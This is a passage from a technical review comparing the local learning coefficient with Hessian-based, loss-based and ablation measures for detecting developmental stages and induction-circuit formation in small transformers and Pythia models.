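To find the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the noisy LLC estimates using a Gaussian process, a standard smoothing method. They place a boundary where the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step $t$ is zero. They use the logarithm because the estimates change more slowly as training goes on. If the curve flattens without turning, its slope may never reach zero, so they accept the point where it is closest to zero, provided the slope there is within a set tolerance.

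They list the choices that affect the result, which are the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether to differentiate with respect to $t$ or $\log t$. Some boundaries depend on these choices more than others. Because

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log t}=t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt},$$

both slopes are zero at the same steps, so the peaks and troughs of a given smooth curve do not depend on which one is used. The boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are a peak and a trough. At step 900 the estimate rises on both sides, so that boundary depends on the tolerance.

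The sampler's settings can also move the boundaries. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, re-estimated the LLC of the same training run on more than a dozen kinds of text. They raised $n\beta$ from about 22 to 30 and doubled the pull $\gamma$ to 200. For some kinds of text, including scientific abstracts, the fall in the LLC now ran from step 5,500 to step 8,000. For others, including children's stories and most natural languages, it flattened out. They think the new settings are a more likely cause than the text. If so, the settings moved one end of a 2,000-step stage by 1,000 steps.

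Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with different seeds and found the first four stages in all five runs. In three runs, the procedure also split the final stage. They drew no conclusions from these splits because the estimates are noisy late in training.

### When the circuit markers change

This model's induction circuit consists of two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the previous-token heads with a matching score, which measures a head's attention to the immediately preceding token in random sequences. They tracked the induction heads with the prefix-matching score and the model's behaviour with the in-context learning score.

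They also computed a composition score, which depends only on the weights and shows whether a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer writes:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}.$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the first-layer head writes, and $W_{QK}$ determines how the second-layer head matches queries with keys. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if the second-layer head forms its keys from the same directions that the first-layer head writes to, as an induction head must.

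These markers change over a long period. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the composition scores between the previous-token heads and the induction heads rise gradually from about step 2,000, and that their slope changes abruptly at about step 8,500. Attention to the previous token increases slightly before step 6,500 and keeps rising until about step 17,000. The prefix-matching and in-context learning scores change mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

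The LLC boundaries at steps 8,500 and 17,000 agree well with the start and end of the main rise in prefix matching. The markers provide much weaker support for the boundary at step 6,500, since the previous-token heads were already forming by then and continued to form for another 10,000 steps. A measure that doesn't change at step 6,500 therefore doesn't match the LLC, but it hasn't clearly missed an event in the formation of the circuit.

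Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses the batch size and the context length to predict when induction heads emerge. For this model, with a batch of 100 sequences and a context of 1,024 tokens, it predicts about 145 million tokens, or step 1,400, but the prefix-matching scores rise at least six times later. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to models at least 15 times as large, with a different architecture, so this error is only weak evidence about its accuracy for ordinary language models. It does show that the formula can't replace measuring when induction heads emerge in this model.

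### The Hessian trace

Wang and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace of the whole model with Hutchinson's method, using 50 random vectors and 100 text samples at each checkpoint. The trace shows the transitions at steps 900 and 8,500. It does not distinguish the n-gram stage from the previous-token stage, and it keeps rising after step 17,000, when the LLC has mostly levelled off.

Judged by the markers, the trace does reasonably well. It changes when the prefix-matching scores begin to rise, which is the clearest event in the circuit's formation. But it doesn't show when formation ends. The curvature keeps growing up to step 50,000, although the induction heads have been in place for 30,000 steps by then.

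Wang and colleagues consider the agreement between the two measures significant because the estimators work so differently that they are unlikely to share errors. But the calculation for quadratic losses showed that a strong pull can make the estimated LLC little more than a rescaled trace, in which case the two measures would agree whatever the network was doing. The curves for this model differ in shape, so the LLC estimate must also reflect something other than the trace.

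This difference could simply come from how the estimate treats steep directions. With the settings of Hoogland and colleagues, a direction counts almost fully once its curvature is well above about 5, and with the later settings once it is well above about 7. Wang and colleagues report that the largest Hessian eigenvalue reaches about 5,000. If the curvature of one direction rises from 500 to 5,000, the trace increases by 4,500 and the estimated LLC by less than 0.01. So if a few steep directions kept getting steeper, that would be enough to make the trace rise after step 17,000 while the estimated LLC stays level. In the previous-token stage, a drop in moderate curvatures could likewise lower the estimate without visibly changing the trace. Neither explanation involves the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC in theory. One could test both by computing the soft count of eigenvalues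 from the quadratic formula at the same checkpoints.

The trace is also harder to read because it is noisy, and on computer code the noise was bad enough that Wang and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They suspect a problem with their method, since some earlier runs with less compute were less noisy. Sharing random noise across checkpoints smoothed the LLC curve, which may explain part of the difference between the two measures. Reusing the same random vectors and text samples at every checkpoint can smooth the trace in the same way.

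The trace was also easier to tune. Wang and colleagues found that changing its two settings affected little except the noise. With their settings, the LLC takes 800 gradients per checkpoint and the trace takes 50 Hessian-vector products, which is about an eighth as much compute on batches of equal size, although they describe the compute as comparable. Averaging over more vectors would reduce the trace's noise, and there is spare compute to do so before the trace uses as much as the LLC.

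### The Fisher information trace and the Hessian rank

The Fisher information matrix is closely related to the Hessian, but one computes it on text that the model itself generates. Its trace is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability:

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,I(w)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid w)}\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_w\log p(x\mid w)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

This measure is based on a squared length, which is never negative, so positive and negative curvature cannot cancel as they can in the Hessian trace. Wang and colleagues estimated it with 30 generated samples and five random vectors per checkpoint. The curve had much the same shape as the Hessian trace's but was noisier, partly because they had to generate new text at every checkpoint. They did not pursue the measure further. It supports the Hessian trace result but adds no information about the circuit.

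The Hessian rank should be closer to the LLC, but Wang and colleagues found no clear gap in the spectrum for setting the threshold for counting eigenvalues. Their method replaces a sharp step at the threshold with a polynomial $p$ that is close to 0 for eigenvalues below it and close to 1 for those above. The trace of $p(H)$ is then approximately the number of eigenvalues above the threshold, and Hutchinson's method can estimate it using only Hessian-vector products.

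The polynomial is accurate only within a chosen range, which has to include every eigenvalue, and the spectrum changes a lot during training. Wang and colleagues tried two solutions. The fixed method used a range of −1,000 to 6,000 and a threshold of 500. This applies the same rule to every checkpoint but is too coarse early in training, when all eigenvalues are much smaller. In the adaptive method, the range followed the largest eigenvalue and the threshold was 7% of it. This gives better resolution early in training, but the estimate can change just because the threshold has moved.

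Neither method worked well. The fixed curve somewhat resembled the Hessian trace but barely changed early in training, and the adaptive curve was not interpretable. Both curves varied little relative to their overall level. Wang and colleagues call the results preliminary and inconclusive, and suggest first testing the rank in a model small enough to compute the exact spectrum.

Their caution was justified, because a threshold of 500 is about a hundred times the curvature at which directions begin to count substantially towards the estimated LLC. The rank and the estimated LLC were therefore describing different parts of the spectrum. Lowering the threshold would take much more compute. A polynomial of degree 100 over a range of 7,000 needs roughly 100 units of curvature to rise from 0 to 1, so separating a curvature of 5 from zero would take a degree of well over 1,000, with one Hessian-vector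 product per degree. Near-zero eigenvalues can also distort the count. If the polynomial equals 0.001 at zero, the model's 3.4 million directions can add about 3,400. This kind of error may be why the curves varied so little. The experiment shows that the rank is hard to estimate, but not whether it would detect the circuit.

### The loss curve and the weight norm

Hoogland and colleagues plot the language model's loss and weight norm, with their slopes, next to the LLC. They remark that two of the stage boundaries in their regression model are clearly visible in the loss, but those in the language model are not. The language model's loss does have a noticeable bump after the LLC falls. Olsson and colleagues had already linked such a bump to induction heads, so the loss provides some evidence that the circuit is forming, but it doesn't clearly separate the previous-token stage from the stages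 before and after it.

Whether the weight norm detects circuit formation remains an open question. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from its curve and do not compare its slope with the circuit markers. Researchers could make this comparison from the saved checkpoints with little extra work.

A circuit can form with little visible change in the ordinary loss, because that loss is an average over all tokens and induction heads help only with those that complete a repeated pattern. If these make up 3% of the tokens and the loss on them falls by 2 nats, the average falls by only 0.06 nats, spread over thousands of steps during which the loss on other tokens also changes. Better predictions on some tokens can also be offset by worse predictions on others. Wang and colleagues find signs that some first-layer heads forget simple token patterns while the second layer learns more complex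 ones, and the average loss may barely change during such an exchange.

### Loss on chosen text

If averaging the loss hides the circuit, one can average over text where the circuit matters more. Wang and colleagues evaluated the model on code from GitHub, where variable names and syntax recur constantly. The loss on this code shows induction developing more clearly than the loss on ordinary text does. Measuring it requires only forward passes through the network, with no sampling or derivatives.

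They also compared the model with smaller transformers trained in the same way. If $M$ is the smaller model, $f_w$ the model under study and $S_{\le k}$ the first $k$ tokens of a text of length $K$, the loss against the smaller model is

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(M(S_{\le k})\,\big\|\,f_w(S_{\le k})\bigr),$$

averaged over many texts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. The quantity falls while the model under study learns what the smaller one knows, and rises when it starts to make different predictions. A transformer without attention layers can learn only bigrams, so comparing the model with one brings out the bigram stage. A one-layer transformer also learns n-grams but cannot form an ordinary induction circuit. The two-layer model begins to diverge from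 it around the previous-token stage.

This result considerably weakens the case for the LLC, because a forward-pass measure also changes at about the time the LLC falls. Training a reference model of this size takes about 6 GPU-hours, while computing the LLC curve takes around 200. Even the shorter LLC estimates for the additional seeds took about 2 TPU-hours, compared with about 1.5 for training those models.

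Using the loss on code as a detector requires some idea of what to look for, and Wang and colleagues already knew that induction heads would form. A researcher without this knowledge could monitor many kinds of text and watch for one that departs from the rest. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this might work, since the LLC curves for most kinds of text were close to vertical shifts of each other and only those for programming languages looked clearly different. The comparison with a one-layer model requires less foresight, since it only assumes that the second layer will do something a single layer cannot. It is also less specific, because anything the second layer adds would increase the divergence. The false alarm rate is unknown for both methods.

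The next table compares the measures with the markers of the circuit and gives the main computation per checkpoint.

| Measure | While previous-token attention rises (6,500–8,500) | While prefix matching rises (8,500–17,000) | Computation per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated LLC | falls, though not in every run | rises, then levels off | 800 to 4,000 gradients |
| Hessian trace | no distinct change | visible change at the start, none at the end | 50 Hessian-vector products |
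| Fisher trace | like the Hessian trace, noisier | like the Hessian trace, noisier | 5 products, plus generating text |
| Hessian rank | inconclusive | inconclusive | about 100 products |
| Ordinary loss | no clear boundary | bump | forward passes |
| Loss on code | no separate result | brings out induction | forward passes |
| Loss against a one-layer model | begins to diverge | no separate result | forward passes, plus training the smaller model once |
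| Weight norm | not assessed | not assessed | one pass over the weights |

### The fall before the induction heads

The LLC contributes most clearly in this model between steps 6,500 and 8,500, where it falls while the Hessian trace shows no separate stage. Because of this fall, Hoogland and colleagues treat the formation of previous-token heads as its own stage, followed by the stage in which induction heads form. The fall is surprising because one might expect a network to become more complex when it acquires a new part. They suggest that it may be related to interactions between heads, but leave the explanation open.

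However, this fall is not a reliable sign of previous-token heads. Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way and found that some runs had no stage in which the LLC of the whole model decreased, but every run still formed at least one previous-token head and one induction head. By contrast, all five of Hoogland and colleagues' seeds had the previous-token stage. The sampler settings also differed, so it is unclear whether the models or the LLC estimates explain the discrepancy. In every run, the LLC restricted to certain individual heads did fall after the n-gram stage, which is one reason to measure parts of the model separately.

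The LLC can also fall when no induction circuit forms. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimated LLC of a one-layer model fell between steps 400 and 900, though they did not investigate this closely. A researcher who saw the LLC fall in an unfamiliar network would therefore still have to find out what had changed.

In both models, the estimated LLC falls before a bump in the loss, and a larger gradient may explain this. The gradient may grow when the loss is about to drop faster, which would lower the estimate whether or not the degeneracy has changed. With $n\beta=22$ and $\gamma=100$, a gradient of length 1 along directions without curvature lowers the estimate by about 5. The effect is smaller along curved directions and may be negligible here. Plotting the length of the gradient next to the LLC would help to show whether it explains the fall, and training already computes the gradient.

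### Evidence from other runs and models

Later studies of this architecture come largely from the same group of researchers, so they are not independent replications. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) use the same model and three more seeds. They measure susceptibilities, which approximately describe how the LLC restricted to one attention head would change if a given token became slightly more likely in a given context. For tokens that complete a repeated pattern, the average susceptibility stays small until about step 2,000, then increases slowly, and begins to increase rapidly sometime before step 10,000. This follows the composition scores more closely than the whole-model LLC does, because the whole-model LLC has no boundary near step 2,000.

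They also found an unexpected pattern in two-dimensional maps of the susceptibilities. During training, space characters that follow other spaces separated from the remaining tokens, in an order that reflected the number of spaces before them. They infer that the model learns to count spaces, but they cannot fully explain how. Researchers proposed the LLC for making this kind of discovery, though this one came from a more detailed measure derived from the LLC. They did not test whether the loss on such spaces would have shown the same development.

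The Pythia models, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, provide independent evidence on the markers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token developed at strikingly regular times across random seeds of the same architecture, although their position in the network varied. This regularity allows a stricter test of the LLC. If a fall in the LLC marks the formation of previous-token heads, it should occur at a similarly regular time in these models, whose training the LLC's proponents did not design.

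## Telling individual attention heads apart

A curve for the whole language model cannot show which of its sixteen attention heads has changed. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the LLC of each head over the same training run. They also tracked each head's Hessian trace and how much the loss rose when they removed the head's output (ablation).

### Restricting the LLC to one head or one dataset

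Write the checkpoint as $w^*=(u^*,v^*)$, where $v^*$ stands for the weights of the chosen head and $u^*$ for all the others. The weight-refined LLC keeps $u^*$ fixed and lets only $v$ vary. The data-refined LLC replaces the loss $L$ with $L'$, the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. To apply both restrictions at once, let $V'(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby head weights $v$ with $|L'(u^*,v)-L'(u^*,v^*)|<\epsilon$. The refined LLC is

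$$\lambda=-\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V'(\epsilon/2)}{V'(\epsilon)}.$$

This is the exponent of the volume law again, since halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. The sampling rule becomes

$$v_{t+1}=v_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\Bigl[n\beta\,\nabla_v L'(u^*,v_t)+\gamma\,(v_t-v^*)\Bigr]+\text{noise of variance }\eta.$$

In practice, one computes the ordinary update on batches of the chosen text but applies it only to the chosen weights. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the average rise in $L'$. Training never minimised the loss on code alone, so a checkpoint may be further from a minimum of $L'$ than of the training loss, which can increase the errors from sloping directions.

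The sampler settings affect what the LLC estimates measure. Wang and colleagues used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, and their final estimates for single heads lie roughly between 20 and 50. Dividing by $n\beta$ gives the average rise in the loss during sampling, about 0.7 to 1.7 nats per token. This model predicts the 500th token of a text only about 0.2 nats better than the 50th, so the sampler changed the heads enough to seriously damage the predictions. The estimates therefore measure how sensitive the loss is to large random changes in a head. This sensitivity may differ a lot from the exponent at vanishing tolerance. Wang and colleagues describe the LLC as a kind of ablation that perturbs weights. They don't claim that its exact values are reliable in transformers, but they have some confidence in how it ranks the heads.

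### Grouping the heads by their curves

To check whether these curves reflect what the heads do, Wang and colleagues classified the heads without using the LLC. From attention patterns, they identified two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4, meaning heads 1 and 4 in layer 0, with heads and layers counted from 0), two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7) and a current-token head (0:5), in which each token attends almost entirely to itself. The other eleven are multigram heads, which mainly help to predict common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps.

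For more detail, the researchers replaced a head's output with its average and searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They matched these tokens against templates. For head 1:5, 98% of these tokens closed a bracket, a quotation mark or something similar.

The K-means algorithm sorts curves into a chosen number of groups so that each curve is close to its group's average. Wang and colleagues applied it to each layer separately, after joining each head's LLC curve on ordinary text to its curve on GitHub code. In layer 1, K-means and three other algorithms all separated the two induction heads from the rest. With four groups, the two heads that specialise in paired constructions (1:3 and 1:5) also formed a group. The remaining four heads split into two pairs for no obvious reason.

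In layer 0, the groups match the head types less closely. With two groups, the previous-token heads, the current-token head and the multigram head 0:0 end up together. With three, either 0:5 or 0:0 splits off, depending on the algorithm. Head 0:0 attended mostly to spaces early in training and became an ordinary multigram head later, so its final type describes only part of the history that its curve covers.

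Each layer has only eight curves, too few for standard measures of cluster quality to work well, so Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye. Picking two of eight heads at random would select both induction heads once in 28 attempts on average. The match in layer 1 is therefore unlikely to be luck, though the freedom to choose the number of groups makes it somewhat weaker evidence.

Wang and colleagues also assigned heads from three more training runs to the original run's groups, and most went into the group for their own type. In one run a previous-token head went into the current-token group, and in another the current-token head did not stand out. Two of the four runs have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two have one of each.

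The final LLC also correlates with the number of different multigrams a head has memorised. Wang and colleagues report an $r^2$ (the share of variance explained by a straight line) of 0.78 in layer 0 and 0.81 in layer 1. Each figure comes from at most eight heads, and even with eight, a 95% confidence interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. The final Hessian traces and ablation scores rank the heads similarly, so they may well correlate with the number of multigrams too.

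### Induction heads 1:6 and 1:7

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, finish training with nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but 1:6 has a clearly higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 specialises in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and examined the tokens whose loss rose most. These tokens involved punctuation and special characters more often for 1:6 than for 1:7.

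The curves on code also suggest that the heads formed at different times, because the inflection point and the peak come several thousand steps later for 1:6 than for 1:7. To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated each head in turn and recomputed the in-context learning score, which then reflects the other head's contribution. In both cases, the score falls when the remaining head's LLC on code peaks. When they let both heads vary together, the LLC on code peaks as the ordinary in-context learning score finishes falling.

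This check is fairly clean because removing one head doesn't change what the other writes. Both are in the last layer, and neither reads the other's output. The check is also good evidence that the refined LLC can show when and where part of a circuit forms. The whole-model curve has a single stage between steps 8,500 and 17,000 and does not separate the two heads.

However, the ablated scores give the same two dates using only forward passes, and prefix-matching scores would date each head even more directly. Choosing code also required knowing that induction patterns are common in it. The result covers only one pair of heads, because only one of the three additional runs has two induction heads.

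### The Hessian trace of each head

On ordinary text, the Hessian trace restricted to single heads partly separates the head types in layer 0. The traces of the previous-token heads plateau until these heads' composition scores with the induction heads peak. The traces of the multigram heads share an earlier peak, and head 0:5 stands out by the size of its trace.

The results in layer 1 are ambiguous. Wang and colleagues could plausibly have grouped head 1:6 with the multigram heads. Head 1:7 stands out because its trace peaks later than the other heads' traces. Dating its formation by this peak would place it too late, since the in-context learning scores show that it formed before 1:6.

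Several traces also have noisy plateaus where the LLC curves have clear turning points. Using the end of a plateau as the marker doesn't work for head 1:6, because its second peak might be a real event, the end of a plateau that began at the first peak, or noise. On code, the single-head traces are as inconclusive as the whole-model trace.

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the LLC curves were analyzed with clustering algorithms while the traces were judged by eye. The LLC estimates also used about eight times as much compute as the traces, the same ratio as for the whole model.

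One can estimate the traces with even less. Let $v$ now be one of Hutchinson's random vectors, covering all the weights of the model, and let the subscript $h$ pick out the entries that belong to head $h$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[v_h^\top (Hv)_h\bigr]=\mathrm{Tr}\,H_{hh},$$

where $H_{hh}$ is the block of the Hessian for that head, because the terms that mix different weights average to zero. Each product $Hv$ therefore provides an estimate for all sixteen heads at once. These estimates are noisier than separate ones, but the saved compute pays for many more random vectors. The LLC has no such shortcut, since each head needs its own chains.

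### Ablation as a baseline

Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of ablation. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, mean ablation replaces the output with its average over the dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with the head's output on a different text. The three produce similar curves for most heads, but the curve for head 1:3 has a peak near step 6,500 only under zero ablation, so the choice of replacement can create or hide an apparent event.

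The table compares how well the three measures distinguish particular heads over training.

| Head | Refined LLC | Hessian trace | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 and 0:4 (previous-token) | similar curves | long, noisy plateaus | rises between steps 8,500 and 17,000 |
| 0:5 (current-token) | distinct, though not in every clustering | distinct by size | rises to a peak, then falls |
| 0:0 (spaces, later multigrams) | shaped like other multigram heads, but higher | shares a peak with other multigram heads | distinct for most of training |
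| 1:7 (induction) | groups with 1:6 | later peak | clearly distinct rise |
| 1:6 (induction) | groups with 1:7 | resembles multigram heads | less clearly distinct |

Ablation reveals the unusual early role of head 0:0 better than the LLC does, while the LLC separates heads 1:6 and 0:5 more clearly. Wang and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. They find that resampling ablation distinguishes the types of head best of the three, and that its final scores rank the heads in nearly the same order as the LLC does.

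Ablation needs only forward passes, so it takes much less compute than sampling. The LLC does slightly better in this model, mainly because it separates one induction head more clearly. Wang and colleagues also value the LLC's theoretical basis, which avoids having to choose how to replace an ablated head's output. But estimating the LLC also requires choices, and the loss rises so much during sampling that the estimate is less closely tied to the theory.

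### A circuit found with refined LLCs

Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to find a circuit that nobody had described in this kind of model. They estimated each head's LLC on the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only the simpler multigrams. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, this LLC began to fall for the layer-0 multigram heads while it rose for the layer-1 heads. The researchers suspected that the layer-0 heads were losing simple multigrams as they began to supply information to layer 1.

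They tested this on nested brackets and quotation marks, which head 1:5 helps close. They used path patching, which changes one component's effect on another without altering the rest of the network. When they removed the influence of the layer-0 multigram heads on 1:5, the loss on nested pairs rose, starting at about the time they had predicted. By the end of training, the same change had little effect on pairs that were not nested. The composition scores between the two groups of heads also increased from about step 8,500.

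The LLC's proponents want to use it to find unknown mechanisms, so this success is more relevant than dating the formation of a familiar circuit. However, the LLC only suggested the circuit, and the proof that it exists comes from path patching. Ablation might have suggested it too, because removing head 0:7 mostly affected word completions such as "transformation" at step 8,500, but by the end of training it affected many of the same brackets as removing 1:5. Wang and colleagues did not test whether someone with only the ablation curves or the traces would have thought of the same circuit.

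Later work moves from whole datasets to single tokens. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses susceptibilities to relate patterns in the text to parts of the model. *Patterning* (2026) uses them to find the tokens that engage the induction circuit most, then gives those tokens more or less weight in training to influence how the circuit forms. This intervention is a stronger test than matching curves, because a measure can change at the right time without identifying which tokens to reweight. A full comparison would also test tokens selected by ablation.

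### Separating curvature from higher-order structure

The LLC curves may be clearer than the traces because they reflect higher-order structure, or only because the two measures weight curvature differently. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, distinguished between these explanations in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They first used interventions alone to identify a circuit of 26 components that predicts closing brackets. They then measured the geometry of all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers) at 154 checkpoints.

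Ji and colleagues define the loss as the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, so each checkpoint is an exact minimum and the Hessian there is a Fisher information matrix. They used its eigenvalues to compute a soft count, which equals the LLC estimate when the loss is quadratic, and then measured how much the fourth-order terms add. When the weights were confined to a region where the predictions barely change, this correction was typically about 0.03% of the estimate, so the estimated LLC there is almost exactly the soft count. They also found that standard samplers leave this region, moving each weight by several times its typical size. The large rises in loss in the two-layer model suggest that the same thing happened there.

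The soft count still locates changes better than the trace. Ji and colleagues correlated the changes in each measure between neighbouring checkpoints with the changes in the effect of zero ablation, after adjusting for the loss, the scale of the weights and the training step. For the trace, the median correlation was 0.51 with the component's own ablation curve and 0.50 with the median curve of all components, so the trace mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares. For the soft count, computed with a weak pull, the correlation was 0.40 with the component's own curve and only 0.13 with the median curve.

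The soft count tracks the ablation effect mainly outside the circuit, which limits its use for circuit detection. The correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence along directions that the data already constrain. The curvature in these directions grows, which raises the trace, but the soft count barely changes because it already includes them almost fully.

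A measure simpler than either of these performed best. Ji and colleagues scaled a component's output slightly up and down and measured how sharply the divergence rose. Changes in this sharpness correlated at 0.97 with changes in the effect of zero ablation, and once they adjusted for it, the trace had almost no remaining association with the ablation effect. A high correlation is expected because scaling an output down partially ablates it. But the measure needs only forward passes and doesn't require choosing a replacement value.

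Measuring components one at a time can also miss a role that several of them share. Removing all eight heads of layer 0 in Pythia-1B together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each head separately. The sum of their traces follows the sum of the separate effects but not the joint effect. These results come from one model and one synthetic task. The correlation between the components' final LLC estimates and their ablation effects fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on natural text with brackets.

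### Weight norm and effective rank

Wang and colleagues do not report the weight norm or effective rank of individual heads, so among the simpler geometric measures, they have shown that the refined LLC has an advantage only over curvature.

The missing comparison would take very little work, because the composition scores already require the norms of each head's combined matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. These products are better to measure than the raw weights, because multiplying a head's query matrix by 10 and dividing its key matrix by 10 leaves its attention unchanged. Each product has at most 32 non-zero singular values in this model, so its effective rank lies between 1 and 32.

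The effective rank may differ between types of head, because an induction head has to match many tokens, whereas a previous-token head mainly needs the directions that encode position. Running K-means on these curves would show whether one can group the heads by type without evaluating the loss.

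## In-context linear regression and the Hessian

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct published claim that the LLC outperforms the Hessian. Hoogland and colleagues trained a much smaller transformer to do linear regression from examples in its input. They divide its training into five stages and report that Hessian measures miss three of the four boundaries between them.

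### The task and the stages

Each training sequence has a hidden rule, a vector $t$ of four random numbers, and eight examples of it. An example consists of an input $x_k$, also four random numbers, and an output

$$y_k=t\cdot x_k+\text{noise of variance }0.125.$$

At each example, the transformer receives the earlier pairs and the current input, and predicts the output. The loss is the average squared error of the eight predictions. Every sequence has a new rule, so the transformer cannot store the rule in its weights and has to infer it from the earlier pairs.

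Always predicting zero gives a loss of 4.125. Even without noise, each example reveals at most one of the rule's four unknown directions, so no method can achieve a loss below $(4+3+2+1)/8+0.125=1.375$. Reading the examples can therefore lower the loss by at most 2.75.

The model has 51,717 weights and two layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps without weight decay. The stage boundaries are set where the smoothed LLC curve is flat, as in the language model.

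| Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21 | predicts close to zero for every input |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | learns to use the examples |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12 | gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44 | many normalisation weights shrink towards zero |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +4 | no significant change found |

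A network that ignores the examples does best by predicting zero, because the rules average to zero. The model's predictions are closest to zero slightly after step 1,000, when their mean square is about 0.1, less than the noise variance. From then until step 40,000, the loss falls by 2.21, about 80% of the largest reduction possible from using the examples.

Hoogland and colleagues measure this ability with two in-context learning scores. The first is the loss at the fourth example minus the loss at the first, which measures how well the model locates the rule. The second compares the loss at the eighth example with the loss at the fourth, which measures how well the model refines its estimate. As the model first improves on early examples, it temporarily gets worse on late ones. The score for late examples levels off at about step 23,000, but the score for early examples improves throughout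 training.

After step 40,000, the loss hardly changes but the estimated LLC falls by 56. Repeated estimates of the LLC have an average standard deviation of 4.2, so this fall is much larger than the noise, though the small rise after step 320,000 is not. All five seeds show the same five stages with very little variation.

### What the Hessian curves show

Hoogland and colleagues used the PyHessian library to estimate the Hessian trace and the largest eigenvalues on a batch of 1,024 samples. Curvature and the LLC rise together after step 1,000. At about step 20,000 the curvature starts to fall, while the LLC keeps rising until step 40,000. Both then fall until about step 120,000, when the curvature starts to rise again while the LLC keeps falling.

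In this model, the estimated LLC and the Hessian trace move in opposite directions for long periods, so they are not interchangeable. The estimate can be little more than a rescaled trace when the sampler is pulled strongly towards the checkpoint, but here it must contain other information.

The one boundary that the Hessian reveals is probably the one at step 126,000, since the curvature turns about 6,000 steps earlier and the evenly spaced checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart. But counting boundaries this way favours the LLC, because Hoogland and colleagues drew them from the LLC curve, so the LLC was bound to match all four. If they had instead drawn boundaries where the curvature turns, at steps 20,000 and 120,000, the Hessian would match both and the LLC would miss the first.

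The number of boundaries, four, also depends on the procedure. The LLC peaks at step 40,000 and reaches a trough at step 320,000. At steps 1,000 and 126,000 it only flattens before continuing in the same direction, so whether these steps count as boundaries depends on how close to zero the slope must be. With a looser tolerance, Hoogland and colleagues found several more candidates.

Even by this count, the loss curve shows two of the four boundaries, while the Hessian shows one. Hoogland and colleagues note that the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss, which requires no extra computation. The LLC has an advantage over the loss only after step 40,000.

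### Scoring against changes in behaviour

A fairer comparison uses changes that researchers can date without the LLC. The in-context learning scores and the near-zero predictions each give one such date. Hoogland and colleagues also tested the model on inputs with variance $g$ instead of 1. Its predictions for these inputs shrank between steps 1,000 and 4,000, then recovered for moderately large inputs until about step 23,000. For extreme inputs, with $g$ above about 30, the predictions moved closer to zero until roughly step 80,000. Between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, these predictions moved away from zero again, and accuracy deteriorated for all inputs with $g$ above about 3.

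| Step | Change in behaviour | Estimated LLC | Hessian trace and largest eigenvalues | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after 1,000 | predictions closest to zero | boundary | no turn reported | visible boundary |
| 4,000 | outputs for unusual inputs begin to recover | no boundary | no turn reported | no boundary reported |
| 23,000 | refinement from late examples levels off | no boundary | turn at about 20,000 | no boundary reported |
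| 75,000–80,000 | predictions for extreme inputs begin to move away from zero | no boundary | no turn reported | no boundary reported |
| 130,000 | this movement ends | boundary at 126,000 | turn at about 120,000 | no boundary reported |

The LLC and the Hessian each match two of the five changes, and the loss matches one. The row for step 23,000 is the most relevant because it concerns the ability the model was trained to acquire, and the Hessian's timing is better than the LLC's in that row.

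This is still weak evidence for either measure. A turn placed at random on a logarithmic scale between steps 1,000 and 500,000 would fall within 15% of one of these dates about a quarter of the time. The dates are also approximate, and the five changes are not equally important.

Hoogland and colleagues mostly date changes in the weights by stage, which makes them harder to use. The matrix that embeds the inputs and outputs begins to lose one of its five directions in the second half of the stage ending at step 40,000. Several attention heads also begin to attend to fixed positions regardless of the input. The embedding change begins as the LLC's rise slows, according to Hoogland and colleagues, but the curvature also changes direction at about that time. Plotting all these quantities at the same checkpoints would allow a proper comparison.

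### Do the largest eigenvalues explain the difference?

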